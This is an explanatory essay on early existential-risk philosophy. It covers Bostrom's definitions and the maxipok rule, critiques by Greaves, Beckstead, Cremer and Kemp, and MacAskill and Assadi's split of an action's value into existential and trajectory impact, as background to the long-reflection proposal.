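# Maxipok, Astronomical Waste and Safety Before Speed: Early Existential-Risk Rules Behind the Long Reflection

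## Existential risk, the long reflection and the ideas that came first

An existential risk is a risk of the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life, or of the permanent and drastic loss of its potential for desirable development. If either happens, it is an existential catastrophe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the concept in 2002, and by 2013 he had added three pieces of advice: maximize the chance of an acceptable outcome, accept delay if it improves safety, and keep options open while it is uncertain what is valuable. From 2018, two other Oxford philosophers, William MacAskill and Toby Ord, proposed a "long reflection", a long period in which a secure humanity would work out what is valuable before doing anything irreversible. The proposal seems to continue Bostrom's advice, but it is unclear whether it follows from it, since a rule for avoiding catastrophe may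 leave open what a civilization should do once it is safe.

### What makes a risk existential

In his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, Bostrom sorted risks by scope (how many people they threaten) and intensity (how badly). Scope can be personal, local or global, and intensity can be endurable or terminal. People can recover from an endurable harm or find ways to cope with it, while a terminal harm kills them or permanently cripples them and takes away most of their chance of the life they aspire to. This gives six categories. For example, a stolen car is personal and endurable, a genocide is local and terminal, and the thinning of the ozone layer is global and endurable. Bostrom called the global, terminal risks existential, and defined them as those whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

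Extinction is only one of the outcomes in that box. For an individual, Bostrom counts permanent severe brain injury and life imprisonment as terminal, along with death. A civilization can similarly survive but permanently lose almost all of its potential. That permanence separates these cases from ordinary disasters. Bostrom wrote that a Nazi-style Reich lasting ten years would be extremely horrible but still endurable, because humanity could eventually recover.

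Bostrom divided existential risks into four classes. A bang is a sudden extinction, whether accidental or deliberate, for instance through an engineered virus. In a crunch, human life continues but never reaches "posthumanity", his word for a society of technologically enhanced beings who are far more intelligent and longer-lived than people today. This would happen if, for example, a world government permanently stopped technical progress. In a shriek, some form of posthumanity arrives but realizes only a very narrow band of what is possible and desirable, perhaps because an intolerant regime with mistaken religious or ethical convictions has made itself permanent. In a whimper, a posthuman civilization arises but then slowly and irrevocably evolves until the things we value have almost disappeared. Competition might, for example, favour beings who devote no resources to play and who may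 not even be conscious. Only a bang is an extinction by definition. Bostrom thought crunches much less likely than bangs, but he gave shrieks a substantial probability, so lost potential was an important part of his definition of existential risk.

Torres (2015), in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, pointed out that Bostrom's 2002 paper defines the term in more than one way. The definitions can give different results. The six boxes measure a terminal loss against the life that the victims aspire to, while the definition in words measures it against the potential of intelligent life. Bostrom gave Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* as an example of a crunch, but Huxley's citizens are conditioned from birth to like their lot and hardly fall short of their own aspirations. It is therefore not clear that they have lost much by the wording of the boxes, even though they have lost nearly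 everything by the definition in words.

"Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority", Bostrom's 2013 paper, redefines an existential risk as one that could bring about the "premature extinction" of intelligent life that began on Earth, or could permanently destroy most of its potential for "desirable future development". Hilary Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, explains why a definition needs the word "premature". Humanity will eventually die out whatever anyone does, if only through the heat death of the universe, and an extinction that comes as late as physics allows is not a catastrophe that could matter to any decision. Bostrom's earlier definition lacked the word, but he had recognized the point in 2002, when he declined to count it as a whimper if civilization used up the resources within its reach after realizing a good part of its potential.

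"Desirable" is the more troublesome addition. In 2002 Bostrom used the word in his account of shrieks, and he admitted there that nobody can tell which scenarios are shrieks without knowing what is desirable, though he thought that some would qualify on most reasonable interpretations. The interpretation matters a great deal in one of his examples, where a desirable future must contain as many as possible of the people now alive. On that view, even a smooth passage to a fully developed posthuman world eighty years from now would come too late, and the delay would count as an existential catastrophe, unless medical advances extend life or most people have themselves frozen. Bostrom did not try to resolve the point. Even the class of bangs rests on an assumption about value. Bostrom accepted that if it were better not to exist, as Schopenhauer argued, a species that chose to stop reproducing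 would not have suffered an existential disaster.

### Expected value and two ways of counting people

Arguments about existential risk rely heavily on expected value, the standard tool for comparing actions with uncertain results. One multiplies the probability of each possible result of an action by its value, adds up the products, and chooses the action with the highest sum. In the podcast interview *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), MacAskill explained the method with a glass of beer that is 99 percent likely to be delicious and 1 percent likely to be poisoned. If the pleasure has a value of 1 and death has a value of −*d*, drinking has an expected value of 0.99 − 0.01*d*, which is negative when *d* is greater than 99. Death is much more than 99 times as bad as a beer is good, so one should not drink it.

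Bostrom reasoned about existential risk in much the same way. He thought it would be misguided to put the probability of an existential disaster below 25 percent, but that even a figure of around 1 percent would call for very serious attention, given the stakes. These probabilities are subjective, meaning that they express what people can reasonably believe on the evidence they have. Before the first atomic explosion, some people worried that the blast might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have done so, but Bostrom still counted the test as an existential risk because, given what was known at the time, there was some chance of disaster.

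The calculation requires values as well as probabilities, and philosophers disagree most sharply about those values when two outcomes differ in who will ever exist. On the total view, an outcome is better the more well-being it contains, whoever has it and whenever they live, so a future with twenty billion happy people is twice as good as one with ten billion equally happy people. On a person-affecting view, our duties are mainly to people who exist or will exist anyway, so failing to create happy people is no loss. For example, a couple who decide against having a child who would have been happy deprive nobody by that decision.

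*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) compares the implications of the total view and the person-affecting view for extinction. On the total view, extinction destroys the value of all the worthwhile lives that would have followed. On the person-affecting view, it is bad only because it makes past or ongoing lives worse. A person-affecting view can in principle cover future people too, so the difference is not a preference for the present over the future. In practice, however, it covers very few of them, because any action with a large effect on the future also changes which sperm fertilizes which egg, and therefore which people come to exist. Our choices then leave hardly any particular future person better or worse off than that same person would have been. Bostrom made an exception for fetuses and fertilized eggs, which may become persons whose lives we can already influence. He also allowed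 that his formulation of the person-affecting view might not be the best one, so his conclusions about it need not hold for every version.

Bostrom's later work introduces the term technological maturity for the stage at which a civilization's economic productivity and control over nature are close to the feasible maximum. A civilization that ran planet-sized computers on the energy of its stars might be near it, and one that cannot yet halt ageing is presumably a long way off. In the 2013 paper, technological maturity took over the role that posthumanity had played in 2002. Posthumanity describes what sort of beings there are, whereas technological maturity describes only what a civilization can do and leaves open what it wants. A mature civilization could therefore have nearly every power that physics permits and use those powers badly. Bostrom calls the worst case flawed realization, in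 which a civilization reaches technological maturity in a way that secures only a small part of the possible value and nobody can correct this afterwards.

### The long reflection and its possible precursors

The Global Priorities Institute, a research centre at Oxford that closed at the end of July 2025, included the long reflection among its topics for future work. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2020), in *A Research Agenda for the Global Priorities Institute*, describe it as a long period, perhaps tens of thousands of years, in which human civilization devotes itself to "working out what is ultimately of value", possibly with improved cognitive abilities. They write that one might argue humanity should go through such a period before making an irreversible decision of immense importance, such as whether to attempt to spread to the stars. They list as research questions whether humanity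 is, or ever will be, in a situation that calls for a long reflection, and how anyone would carry one out. In interviews, MacAskill adds the condition that humanity should first reduce the risk of extinction to almost nothing. The proposed length also varies, from hundreds or thousands of years in the introduction to the January 2018 interview to perhaps a million in MacAskill's remarks that September.

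Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) contains the first definition of existential risk and the rule of thumb called maxipok, which is to maximize the probability of an OK outcome, meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. *Astronomical Waste* (2003) repeats the definition word for word and argues that realistic delays in settling the cosmos matter very little compared with the danger of never settling it. "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority" (2013) added a new definition and the advice to keep options open. MacAskill described the long reflection in two podcast interviews in 2018, one in January and the other in September, the Future of Life Institute's *Moral Uncertainty and the Path to AI Alignment with William MacAskill*. Ord's book *The Precipice* came out in March 2020. *Quotes about the long reflection*, posted the same day by a forum contributor, MichaelA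 (2020), collected the passages the contributor could find on the subject and remarked how few public sources there seemed to be. For its first two years, the idea was therefore available mainly in conversation, which leaves little material for tracing its origins.

Calling one of Bostrom's ideas a precursor of the long reflection can mean three things, each of which needs different evidence. One is documented influence, where someone who proposed the long reflection drew on the earlier idea and left a record of doing so. Such a record exists for astronomical waste. In an exchange from the September interview, which MichaelA reproduces, MacAskill confirmed that the idea was informing his view of how long humanity should wait. A citation in a document that discusses the long reflection is weaker evidence of influence than it looks. Greaves and colleagues list all three of Bostrom's papers,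 but in their pages on catastrophic risk and on longtermism, the view that today's actions differ in social value mainly through their effects on the very distant future. For the long reflection, they credit only MacAskill's January interview.

"Precursor" may also mean a premise that supports the later idea, whether or not anybody knowingly borrowed it. Ten thousand years of deliberation would be absurd if every year of delay were disastrous. Bostrom's claim that delay does little harm compared with extinction answers that objection, at least for people who accept the total view, and would do so even if MacAskill had never read the paper. But this support is only as strong as the premise, and Greaves and colleagues treat it as an open question whether longtermism needs a controversial view such as total utilitarianism.

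The word may also mean only that two ideas resemble each other. In the January interview, MacAskill mentioned Catholic theologians who had asked what a believer should do when priests disagree. Some held that the believer should consider both the disagreement and the severity of the possible sin, which is quite close to applying expected value to moral questions. MacAskill nevertheless called the approach a surprisingly new idea in moral philosophy. Two groups can arrive at similar ideas because they face similar problems, so the resemblance alone isn't evidence of influence or support.

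All three relations leave open what each of Bostrom's ideas implies about who should settle what is valuable, when they should do it, and by what method. The definition of existential risk implies part of an answer. Several of the shriek scenarios of 2002 are cases in which someone settles values early, for everybody and for good. In one, a human mind copied into a computer improves itself until it far outstrips everyone else, then remakes the world to suit its own preferences. In another, a small group controls the first superintelligence and selects its goals. Bostrom wrote that this second scenario would count as a shriek "depending on what those values are", so if the group happened to choose well, there would be no existential catastrophe. The definition depends on which values prevail and sets no condition on who chose them or how long they thought first.

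## Maxipok: maximizing the chance of an acceptable outcome

Maxipok is the rule of conduct that Bostrom drew from his definition of existential risk. Near the end of the 2002 paper, Bostrom proposed that people acting for the good of humankind should "maximize the probability of an okay outcome", and he counted as okay any outcome that avoids existential disaster. The 2013 paper repeats the rule almost word for word, with "catastrophe" in place of "disaster". (The name compresses the instruction: maxi-p-OK.)

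The argument for the rule is that an existential catastrophe would destroy so much value that lowering its probability even slightly is worth more, in expectation, than nearly anything else one could do for humanity. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a guide from the Oxford research centre that Bostrom directed, includes a fairly conservative calculation. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and a billion people can live on it at a time, with lifetimes of about a century, there could be 10¹⁶ future lives. An action that lowers the probability of catastrophe by a millionth of one percentage point (10⁻⁸) then saves 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives in expectation, or a hundred million. The guide gives at least ten billion, which looks like an arithmetical slip, but the argument still works with the smaller number. It also assumes something like the total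 view, since nearly all of these lives belong to people who will never exist if the catastrophe happens.

In both papers, Bostrom called maxipok at best a rule of thumb, a suggestion that other considerations can outweigh, because there are moral aims besides preventing catastrophe. It covers only what people do out of concern for humankind as a whole, and the 2013 paper makes this clearer by referring to impersonal action. It isn't meant to guide a parent deciding how to spend the evening with a sick child. Its purpose is to help people set priorities. Bostrom feared that altruists would waste their effort on "feel-good projects", and he thought existential risk was especially easy to neglect because the goal is abstract and a disaster that has not happened hasn't hurt anyone yet.

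Bostrom left it unclear how much the other moral aims should weigh. In its guide, the Future of Humanity Institute called reducing existential risk a dominant moral priority, given widely accepted assumptions, but only by "deontologically permissible methods", meaning methods that break no moral prohibition. In 2002 Bostrom had gone further. He imagined that a laboratory had built a machine for assembling objects atom by atom, that others would soon copy it, and that somebody would eventually use it to release self-replicating robots that destroy the biosphere. If a country refused to accept controls on the technology, and persuasion and threats had failed, he thought other countries should attack it, using no more force than necessary, despite the usual prohibition on violating national sovereignty. Although Bostrom offered maxipok only as a rule of thumb, he thought preventing catastrophe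 could justify drastic action.

### Satisficing and maximin

Bostrom described maxipok as "a kind of satisficing rule". Satisficing, a term from the economist Herbert Simon, means looking for an option that is good enough instead of the best one. Someone selling a house satisfices if she sets an acceptable price and takes the first offer that reaches it. Maxipok has a similar threshold, since it treats all outcomes that avoid existential catastrophe alike. But it maximizes the probability of reaching that threshold, which is presumably why Bostrom wrote "a kind of". A 90 percent chance of an OK outcome is not good enough if another action offers 91 percent.

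The rule amounts to giving every OK outcome a score of 1 and every catastrophe a score of 0, and then choosing the action with the highest expected score. A full calculation of expected value would use

EV = *pK* + (1 − *p*)*C*,

where *p* is the probability of an OK outcome, *K* is the average value of the OK outcomes and *C* is the average value of the catastrophes. If our actions can change *p* but not *K* or *C*, and *K* is greater than *C*, both methods rank actions in the same order. They can disagree when an action changes *K*, and *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues that this matters a great deal, because acceptable futures differ so much in value.

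A change in *C* can also make them disagree. Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, object that Bostrom's definition puts extinction in a nuclear war in the same category as a billion years of sustainable and equitable human life without major technological progress. Both score 0, so replacing the first with the second would gain nothing under maxipok, though most people would think it a very great gain.

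Some outcomes with a score of 1 are hardly "OK" in the ordinary sense either. Greaves imagines a sadist who creates an astronomical number of people in this century and tortures all of them, after which life returns to normal by 2200. If there are enough victims, the loss is as great as that from extinction. But it is not permanent, so by Bostrom's definition a history that includes this episode can still be an OK outcome. Greaves suggests that one might reasonably exclude the case from the definition, because the dangers that worry people in practice involve lasting losses. The case is still a good reason to accept Bostrom's own statement that maxipok is not an absolute principle.

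Maximin, a better-known rule for choosing under uncertainty, is to choose the action with the best worst-case outcome. Bostrom rejected it because nobody can eliminate existential risk completely. A change in the structure of empty space, set off in a remote galaxy a billion years ago, could reach the Earth at any moment and destroy it. The worst case is therefore about the same whatever we do, and we can improve only the time that remains before it. Suppose we can either work on safety, which leaves a 10 percent chance of extinction, or hold a party, which leaves a 60 percent chance. In the worst case everybody dies tomorrow either way, but the party makes the remaining time more enjoyable, so maximin favours the party. Maxipok favours the work, because it gives a 90 percent chance of avoiding extinction, compared with 40 percent for the party. The argument works whenever every available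 action leaves some chance of early extinction, even without exotic physics.

Bostrom's argument assumes that early extinction is the worst possible outcome, but his own list of shrieks suggests otherwise. He wrote that a world remade to suit one uploaded mind could, in the worst case, be "worse than worthless". If such a world is possible, maximin favours preventing it rather than partying, and the surest way to prevent it might be to cause human extinction. This seems an even better reason to reject maximin here. Bostrom said in a note that his objection does not necessarily apply to the philosopher John Rawls's principle of the same name in welfare economics, which favours arrangements that are best for the worst-off classes.

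### Two classifications and the judgements they need

Applying maxipok requires knowing which outcomes are catastrophes. Bostrom's 2002 classes depend on whether humanity reaches posthumanity, while his 2013 classes depend on whether it reaches technological maturity. The two sets of classes correspond only roughly.

| Class in 2013 | What happens | Nearest class in 2002 | What one needs to recognize it |
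|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before technological maturity | Bang | Facts |
| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity | Crunch | Facts |
| Flawed realization | Humanity reaches technological maturity but secures only a small part of the possible value, and nobody can correct this | Shriek, and some whimpers | Facts and a value judgement |
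| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches technological maturity with good prospects and later loses them permanently | Other whimpers | Facts and a value judgement |

The 2013 scheme covers a case that the 2002 one missed, in which humanity dwindles away over several thousand years without ever becoming posthuman. That fit neither the bangs, which have to be sudden, nor the crunches, in which human life continues, but the later scheme includes extinction at any speed. It also splits the whimpers between two classes. One of Bostrom's main examples of a whimper in 2002 was competition eventually eroding everything we value, and he thought that decisions in the near term might determine whether this happens. By the 2013 definitions, a civilization that starts well but is bound to decay because of the way it reached maturity is a flawed realization. His other main example, conquest by hostile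 aliens in the distant future, is a subsequent ruination. The 2013 paper treats subsequent ruination as unimportant in practice, since all that people can do about it now is to reach maturity in good condition.

In section 3.3 of the 2013 paper, Bostrom wrote that extinction and permanent stagnation have purely descriptive criteria, while the criteria for flawed realization and subsequent ruination are normative. An observer with no moral opinions could in principle find out that humanity had died out or that its technology had stopped developing, but not that a rich and powerful civilization had wasted most of its potential. For instance, unconscious machines might replace human beings and build a hugely productive economy. Whether this is a disaster depends on whether wealth has any value when nobody experiences it. In 2002 Bostrom had admitted this dependence on values only for shrieks,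 but it applies to whimpers too, since he defined them by the disappearance of "the things we value".

The division into descriptive and normative classes is useful, but it only concerns how one recognizes a catastrophe. To count extinction and stagnation as catastrophes in the first place, one must judge that they are bad. Greaves gives several reasons why people might deny this about extinction. Extinction is less clearly terrible on a person-affecting view, and views on which reducing suffering matters much more than adding happiness are less likely to condemn it. Some people also think that humans harm other animals so much that the world would be better without us. Bostrom implicitly accepts that a judgement is necessary when he counts "erroneous collective suicide" as an existential risk, because collective suicide can be erroneous only if there is a right answer about whether it is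 better to exist.

The judgement is easier to dispute for permanent stagnation. The Future of Humanity Institute reasoned that humanity cannot fully realize its potential for creating value without advanced technology, so a permanent failure to develop it would be an existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp reply that this assumes a set of values few people hold, which combines the total view with enthusiasm for posthuman ways of life. They accept that the unpopularity of these values doesn't show that they are wrong. But I think their billion-year example does show that a future can meet the factual criteria for stagnation and still be one that many reasonable people would happily choose.

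Even the question of whether humanity has died out depends partly on value judgements. Greaves argues that the survival of the biological species is not what matters, since our descendants might evolve into another species, or other beings might replace us, without great loss. Her best definition of an extinction catastrophe refers to Earth-originating life that is both intelligent and sentient (capable of feeling), while Bostrom's mentions only intelligent life. If unconscious machines replaced us, this would count as extinction under Greaves's definition but as a flawed realization in Bostrom's 2013 paper. Greaves includes sentience because she thinks it is part of what makes humans morally important.

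### Fixing values at once or leaving them open

What maxipok recommends can depend on which classes of outcome count as catastrophes. Suppose a government must choose between two policies, each with a 90 percent chance of avoiding both extinction and permanent stagnation. One policy fixes humanity's values immediately and irreversibly, using the best moral theory of the day, while the other leaves them for later generations to settle. If only extinction and stagnation count as catastrophes, each policy has a 90 percent chance of an OK outcome, and maxipok gives no reason to prefer either.

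Now add flawed realization. Suppose that the values people would fix today have a 50 percent chance of being good enough to avoid a dismal future, and that values chosen after more thought would have an 80 percent chance. (These figures are invented.) The probabilities of an OK outcome are then

fixing values now: 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45

leaving them open: 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

Maxipok now favours waiting by a wide margin. It would rank the two policies equally only if waiting's chance of avoiding both extinction and stagnation fell from 90 percent to about 56 percent.

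This result depends on later choices being better. If the most fanatical faction would probably win control during the delay, the chance of a good enough choice might be only 40 percent. Waiting would then have a 36 percent chance of an OK outcome, and maxipok would favour fixing values at once. The result also depends on how bad a mistake would be. If today's values would secure 60 percent of the possible value and later ones 95 percent, neither choice would be a flawed realization, and the rule would again rank them equally, despite the large difference in value. Maxipok therefore gives a reason to wait only when haste risks a disaster and waiting makes that disaster less likely.

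The 50 percent measures uncertainty about whether the resulting society would be any good. The government may know exactly what sort of society its policy would produce, so one might object that this is not a proper probability. In 2013 Bostrom answered by treating normative uncertainty much like factual uncertainty, such as the doubts about the first atomic explosion. He gave the example of an event that would reduce biodiversity and have no other significant effects, on people or on any other beings that matter morally. We may be unsure whether biodiversity is valuable for its own sake. But if we are sure that the event would not be good, and think it might be bad, we have some reason to prevent it. He left open exactly how to weigh conflicting moral views.

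In the same section, Bostrom imagined a completely reliable genie that offers to grant humanity any wish about its future, and everybody manages to agree on one. He argued that even with no danger of an accident, a war or a misunderstanding, there would still be a serious existential risk, because people might unwisely choose a future that seemed best to them at the time but was really dismal. In the calculation above, the genie raises the 90 percent to 100 percent but leaves the 50 percent unchanged.

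Unanimous agreement does not solve the problem, since everyone may be making the same mistake. This assumes that what people want at the time can differ from what is actually valuable. Somebody who believes that the best future is by definition the one people now want most would say that a unanimous wish cannot be mistaken. But one can reject that view without believing in objective moral truths. It is enough to think that what matters is what people would want if they were better informed and had thought for longer, because they could easily be wrong about that now. The argument therefore has force for most views on which moral reflection has any point.

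An obvious response to the genie would be to wish for safety and plenty of time to think. Bostrom did not discuss this wish, but it would avoid the mistake he described, as long as it left people able to make a better choice later.

### Where catastrophe begins

Since maxipok scores every outcome as either 1 or 0, it needs a clear line between them. Bostrom's definition, the permanent and drastic destruction of potential, does not always provide one. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, give the example of a totalitarian regime that takes control of the Earth and leaves humanity only a slight chance of escaping. If this isn't an existential catastrophe, the definition leaves out the sort of event that we should try hardest to prevent. But if it is one, and humanity eventually escapes, then the loss of potential was not permanent. They conclude that potential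 comes in degrees and instead define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value.

Greaves reaches a similar position by testing possible meanings of "potential". It might mean the value of the best future that remains possible. Hardly anything would then reduce it, because there is nearly always some minute chance of recovery. Even a regime with only a 1 percent chance of being overthrown would leave humanity's potential intact. Potential might instead mean the value we could expect if humanity acted as well as possible from now on. But a lasting dictatorship is a catastrophe largely because people will not act as well as possible, so this reading excludes some of the main cases. Greaves concludes that potential is best understood as expected value, and that the definition might as well refer to expected value directly.

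Her test can be written as follows. Let *E* be the expected value of the future as things stand, *E*ᴄ its expected value if some event happens, and *E*ₓ its expected value if humanity dies out immediately and painlessly. The event is an existential catastrophe if

*E* − *E*ᴄ > α(*E* − *E*ₓ),

where α is a large fraction. Greaves also prefers to require that the loss be permanent. If the future is worth 100 units in expectation and immediate extinction is worth 0, then with α at 90 percent an event is a catastrophe when it leaves fewer than 10 units. With α at 50 percent, it is a catastrophe when it leaves fewer than 50. Greaves finds either figure reasonable and thinks the vagueness appropriate, because the ordinary concept is vague too. That is fair for a concept, but it is awkward for maxipok. An event that leaves 30 units would be a catastrophe on one figure and not on the other, so it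 would either count fully against an action or not count at all.

The formula also depends heavily on extinction being bad. If extinction would make no difference to the value of the world, *E* and *E*ₓ are equal and the right-hand side is zero. Any permanent loss, however small, would then be an existential catastrophe. Greaves recognizes that her benchmark works only if premature extinction would be enormously bad, and that people who deny this would need a different one. They may still want a concept of existential catastrophe, since many of them would regard a permanent global tyranny as a catastrophe. But their version of maxipok would differ from Bostrom's and might count a painless extinction as an OK outcome.

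I do not think expected value and Bostrom's "potential" are always interchangeable, at least as he used the latter to define flawed realization. Suppose the best possible future is worth 100 units, but humanity's prospects are so poor that the expected value is only 10. A future worth 8 units would be a flawed realization because it would realize only a small part of what was possible. Yet it would lose only a fifth of the expected value, which is not enough for a catastrophe on Greaves's test. Cotton-Barratt and Ord notice a related difference, which is that Bostrom compares the future with the most optimistic possibility, so failing to achieve something extremely good can itself be a catastrophe on his definition. His version of maxipok is therefore more demanding than one based on expected value when humanity's prospects are poor.

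Another difficulty is whether to judge an event by what people could expect at the time or by how things turn out. Greaves prefers the former, as do Cotton-Barratt and Ord. On their definitions, the regime with a slight chance of escape is a catastrophe as soon as it takes power. Suppose people overthrow it after a century and then flourish for a billion years. Their history still contains an existential catastrophe, so it is not an OK outcome if the term is read literally, and someone following maxipok under the regime would see no point in helping the resistance. Greaves also describes a definition based on results, which counts an event as a catastrophe only if it actually causes the loss of a large fraction of the future's value. On that definition, the takeover leaves a 1 percent chance of an OK outcome, and the resistance may be able to raise it.

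Greaves worries that the definition based on results counts trivial events as catastrophes. Helping someone across the road could change which people are later born and so lead to a tyranny a hundred years afterwards, but it seems strange to call the help an existential catastrophe. This matters little for maxipok, which requires only the probabilities of final outcomes, not whether each event along the way was a catastrophe. The definition based on results therefore seems to fit the rule better, even if Greaves is right to prefer another one for general use.

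The genie is a harder case for Greaves's preferred definition. She assumes a fixed value for each possible history of the world and lets only the probabilities change. If those values are the correct ones, an unwise wish is a catastrophe from the moment the genie grants it, even if nobody realizes it. If they are the values people hold when they make the wish, granting it would look like what Cotton-Barratt and Ord call an existential eucatastrophe, an event that greatly increases the expected value of the future. To get Bostrom's result, one has to use the correct values and admit uncertainty about what they are. Greaves's formula allows for this but does not specify how to do it.

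Her treatment of evidence is more helpful here. In one of her cases, a dictatorship secretly makes itself permanent, and the rest of humanity finds out only later. The discovery is terrible news, but it does not make anything worse, so she defines catastrophe by what an event would bring about, not by what it would reveal. The same distinction applies to moral discoveries. If a civilization locks in its values and its philosophers later prove that those values were badly wrong, the catastrophe happened when the civilization locked them in, and the proof only reveals it.

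### Which questions can wait

Some writers want to keep value judgements out of the definition. Cremer and Kemp propose separating the study of catastrophes from debates about whether extinction is bad and which forms of society are good. Greaves reports that Cotton-Barratt and Ord have also seen some advantages in a purely descriptive definition, but she doubts they are decisive. The separation may have merits for research, but it would weaken maxipok. A rule that counted only extinction and stagnation would give no reason to choose between fixing humanity's values today and leaving them open, as in the example of the two policies. It would also permit the genie's worst wish, provided that humanity survived and reached technological maturity.

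People can follow maxipok without a complete account of what is valuable. They need not decide whether the best future would be devoted to art, science or contemplation, or whether our descendants should greatly alter human nature, so long as none of the answers would lead to a catastrophe. But they must judge now which futures would be disastrous, because otherwise they cannot tell which actions to avoid. Bostrom expected wide agreement about extreme cases. In 2013 he gave the example of a small population living miserably in a ruined ecosystem, with powerful technology available that nobody uses. He thought nearly everybody would call this a catastrophe if it could not be reversed.

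People will find it harder to agree about less extreme cases, because a flawed realization is defined by comparison with what was possible. For example, ten billion contented people might have mature technology but never leave the Earth. On the total view, they would have realized only a minute part of the possible value, since they could have filled other solar systems with equally happy people. On a person-affecting view, they may have lost nothing important. Deciding whether this future is OK therefore requires at least a rough position on population ethics, even though the subject looks like one that could wait for a wiser age.

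This is less of an obstacle than it seems, because a realization counts as flawed only if nobody can correct the flaw. If the ten billion people can still change their minds and settle other planets later, they have not yet suffered a flawed realization on any view. They risk one only when they make staying on Earth irreversible. Someone who follows maxipok and is unsure which futures are disastrous therefore has a reason to postpone irreversible choices. Bostrom gave similar advice about keeping options open in the same paper. But the rule does not support postponing these choices forever. A civilization that deliberated endlessly without developing its technology would be permanently stagnant, and one that had mature technology but never put it to good use would be a flawed realization.

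## Whether avoiding catastrophe is enough

Maxipok gives every OK outcome the same score, so anyone who follows it strictly will ignore the difference between a merely acceptable future and a superb one. This does little harm if acceptable futures are all about equally good, or if nothing people do now can affect which one comes about. But Bostrom's argument for the rule relies on the enormous size of the future, which establishes neither condition, as Beckstead (2013) pointed out in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*.

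### Beckstead's adjustment and Bostrom's reply

Beckstead broke the argument into steps. The expected size of humanity's future influence is astronomical, so the expected value of the future is too, and maximizing humanity's long-term potential therefore matters most. Some of our actions can reduce existential risk by an amount that isn't ridiculously small. Which actions are best therefore depends mainly on how they affect existential risk. This last step works only if reducing existential risk is the most effective way to maximize humanity's potential, and Beckstead saw no robust argument for that. If the future is very large, improving anything about it that will last is very important.

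He called such improvements trajectory changes. He used "trajectory" to mean a rough summary of how the world's future unfolds, including how rich and happy people are at each point and how well things are going overall. He counted preventing an existential catastrophe as an extreme trajectory change. The term is more useful if it covers only lasting changes in the future's value that do not come from altering the chance of catastrophe. If Thomas Edison had not invented the light bulb, somebody else would have later, so Edison mostly changed when people got electric light. The US Constitution is different, because the particular men who wrote it could easily have written something else, and it is now hard to amend.

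A natural objection is that future people will be able to correct our mistakes. Beckstead accepted this as a general presumption but thought it could fail in two ways. If values change, later generations may not agree that anything is wrong. And a poor convention can become so entrenched that replacing it isn't worth the effort, which is roughly why people still type on QWERTY keyboards. He therefore proposed the weaker conclusion that what is best to do depends mainly on how our actions change the trajectory, in his broad sense. Anyone who accepts the original conclusion should accept this one too, but it gives much less guidance.

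Beckstead agreed that preventing extinction would do far more good than making the future a millionth better. But which problem is better to work on also depends on how tractable each one is and how much effort already goes into it. In the *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), a participant posting as OscarD observed that these two considerations favor different problems. More people want to prevent extinction than want to improve the long-term trajectory, so work on extinction has more allies, while work on values is more neglected. MacAskill agreed with this framing.

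Bostrom replied by email, and Beckstead published the reply with his essay. Bostrom wrote that one can always make a principle more likely to be correct by weakening it, until one arrives at "do what is best" and has "achieved perfect sterility". He added that many trajectory changes already fall under existential risk, because getting permanently stuck in a radically suboptimal state is an existential catastrophe. He thought the concept is most useful if likely futures divide fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones. If they vary continuously, one needs a more complicated calculation. He gave two reasons to expect a sharp division. Extinction is more or less all or nothing, and many sufficiently good civilizations might "over time asymptote to the optimal track", that is, come ever closer to the best path.

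Bostrom offered the second reason only as "a thought". In the same email he allowed that in some scenarios global values and coordination might vary more or less continuously, and the long-term outcome might vary with them. Beckstead agreed that the main question was whether civilizations that last long enough converge on something near the best. He wrote that unless we can be highly confident that they do, the size of the future is not enough by itself to show that reducing existential risk matters more than other trajectory changes.

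### Existential impact and trajectory impact

In *Beyond Existential Risk*, William MacAskill and Guive Assadi made the disagreement more precise by dividing the effect of an action into two parts. They compare an action *x* with a baseline *b*, in which one simply wastes the time or money under one's control. Px is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe if one takes the action, and Kx is the expected value of the future if one takes it and no catastrophe happens. Pb and Kb are the same quantities for the baseline. If a catastrophe has a value of zero, the action has an expected value of PxKx and the baseline has an expected value of PbKb. Subtracting one from the other and rearranging gives

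gain in expected value = (Px − Pb)Kb + Px(Kx − Kb).

The first term is the action's existential impact, which comes from changing the probability of catastrophe. The second is its trajectory impact, which comes from changing how good the future is if there is no catastrophe. Someone who follows maxipok considers only the first.

Their main example, Strong World Government, shows how this can go wrong. Advanced bioweapons have given small terrorist groups the ability to kill everyone on Earth, and there is a 1 percent chance that one of them will do so this century. A strong world government would reduce this risk to zero. But it would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and permanently increase authoritarian control, which would make civilization 5 percent less valuable at all future times. If there are no other risks and the future without the government has a value of 1, then Pb =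 0.99, Kb = 1, Px = 1 and Kx = 0.95. So

existential impact = (1 − 0.99) × 1 = +0.01

trajectory impact = 1 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.05.

Forming the government lowers expected value from 0.99 to 0.95. It is still the better choice under Maxipok, because a loss of 5 percent is far too small to count as an existential catastrophe.

Ord's *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* represents the value of the future as the area under a curve that shows how well things are going at each moment. On this graph, extinction has a 1 percent chance of ending the curve early and removing nearly the whole area. The world government is certain to lower the curve by 5 percent along its whole length, which removes 5 percent of the area.

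The result depends on the danger being confined to this century. Suppose the same 1 percent risk would return every century, and only the world government could remove it. The chance of surviving six centuries without the government would be 0.99⁶, or about 94 percent, which is below the 95 percent of value that the government preserves. If nearly all the value of the future lies more than six centuries away, the government is the better choice. The example still refutes the claim that reducing existential risk always increases expected value, but in real cases the better choice would depend heavily on how long each danger lasts.

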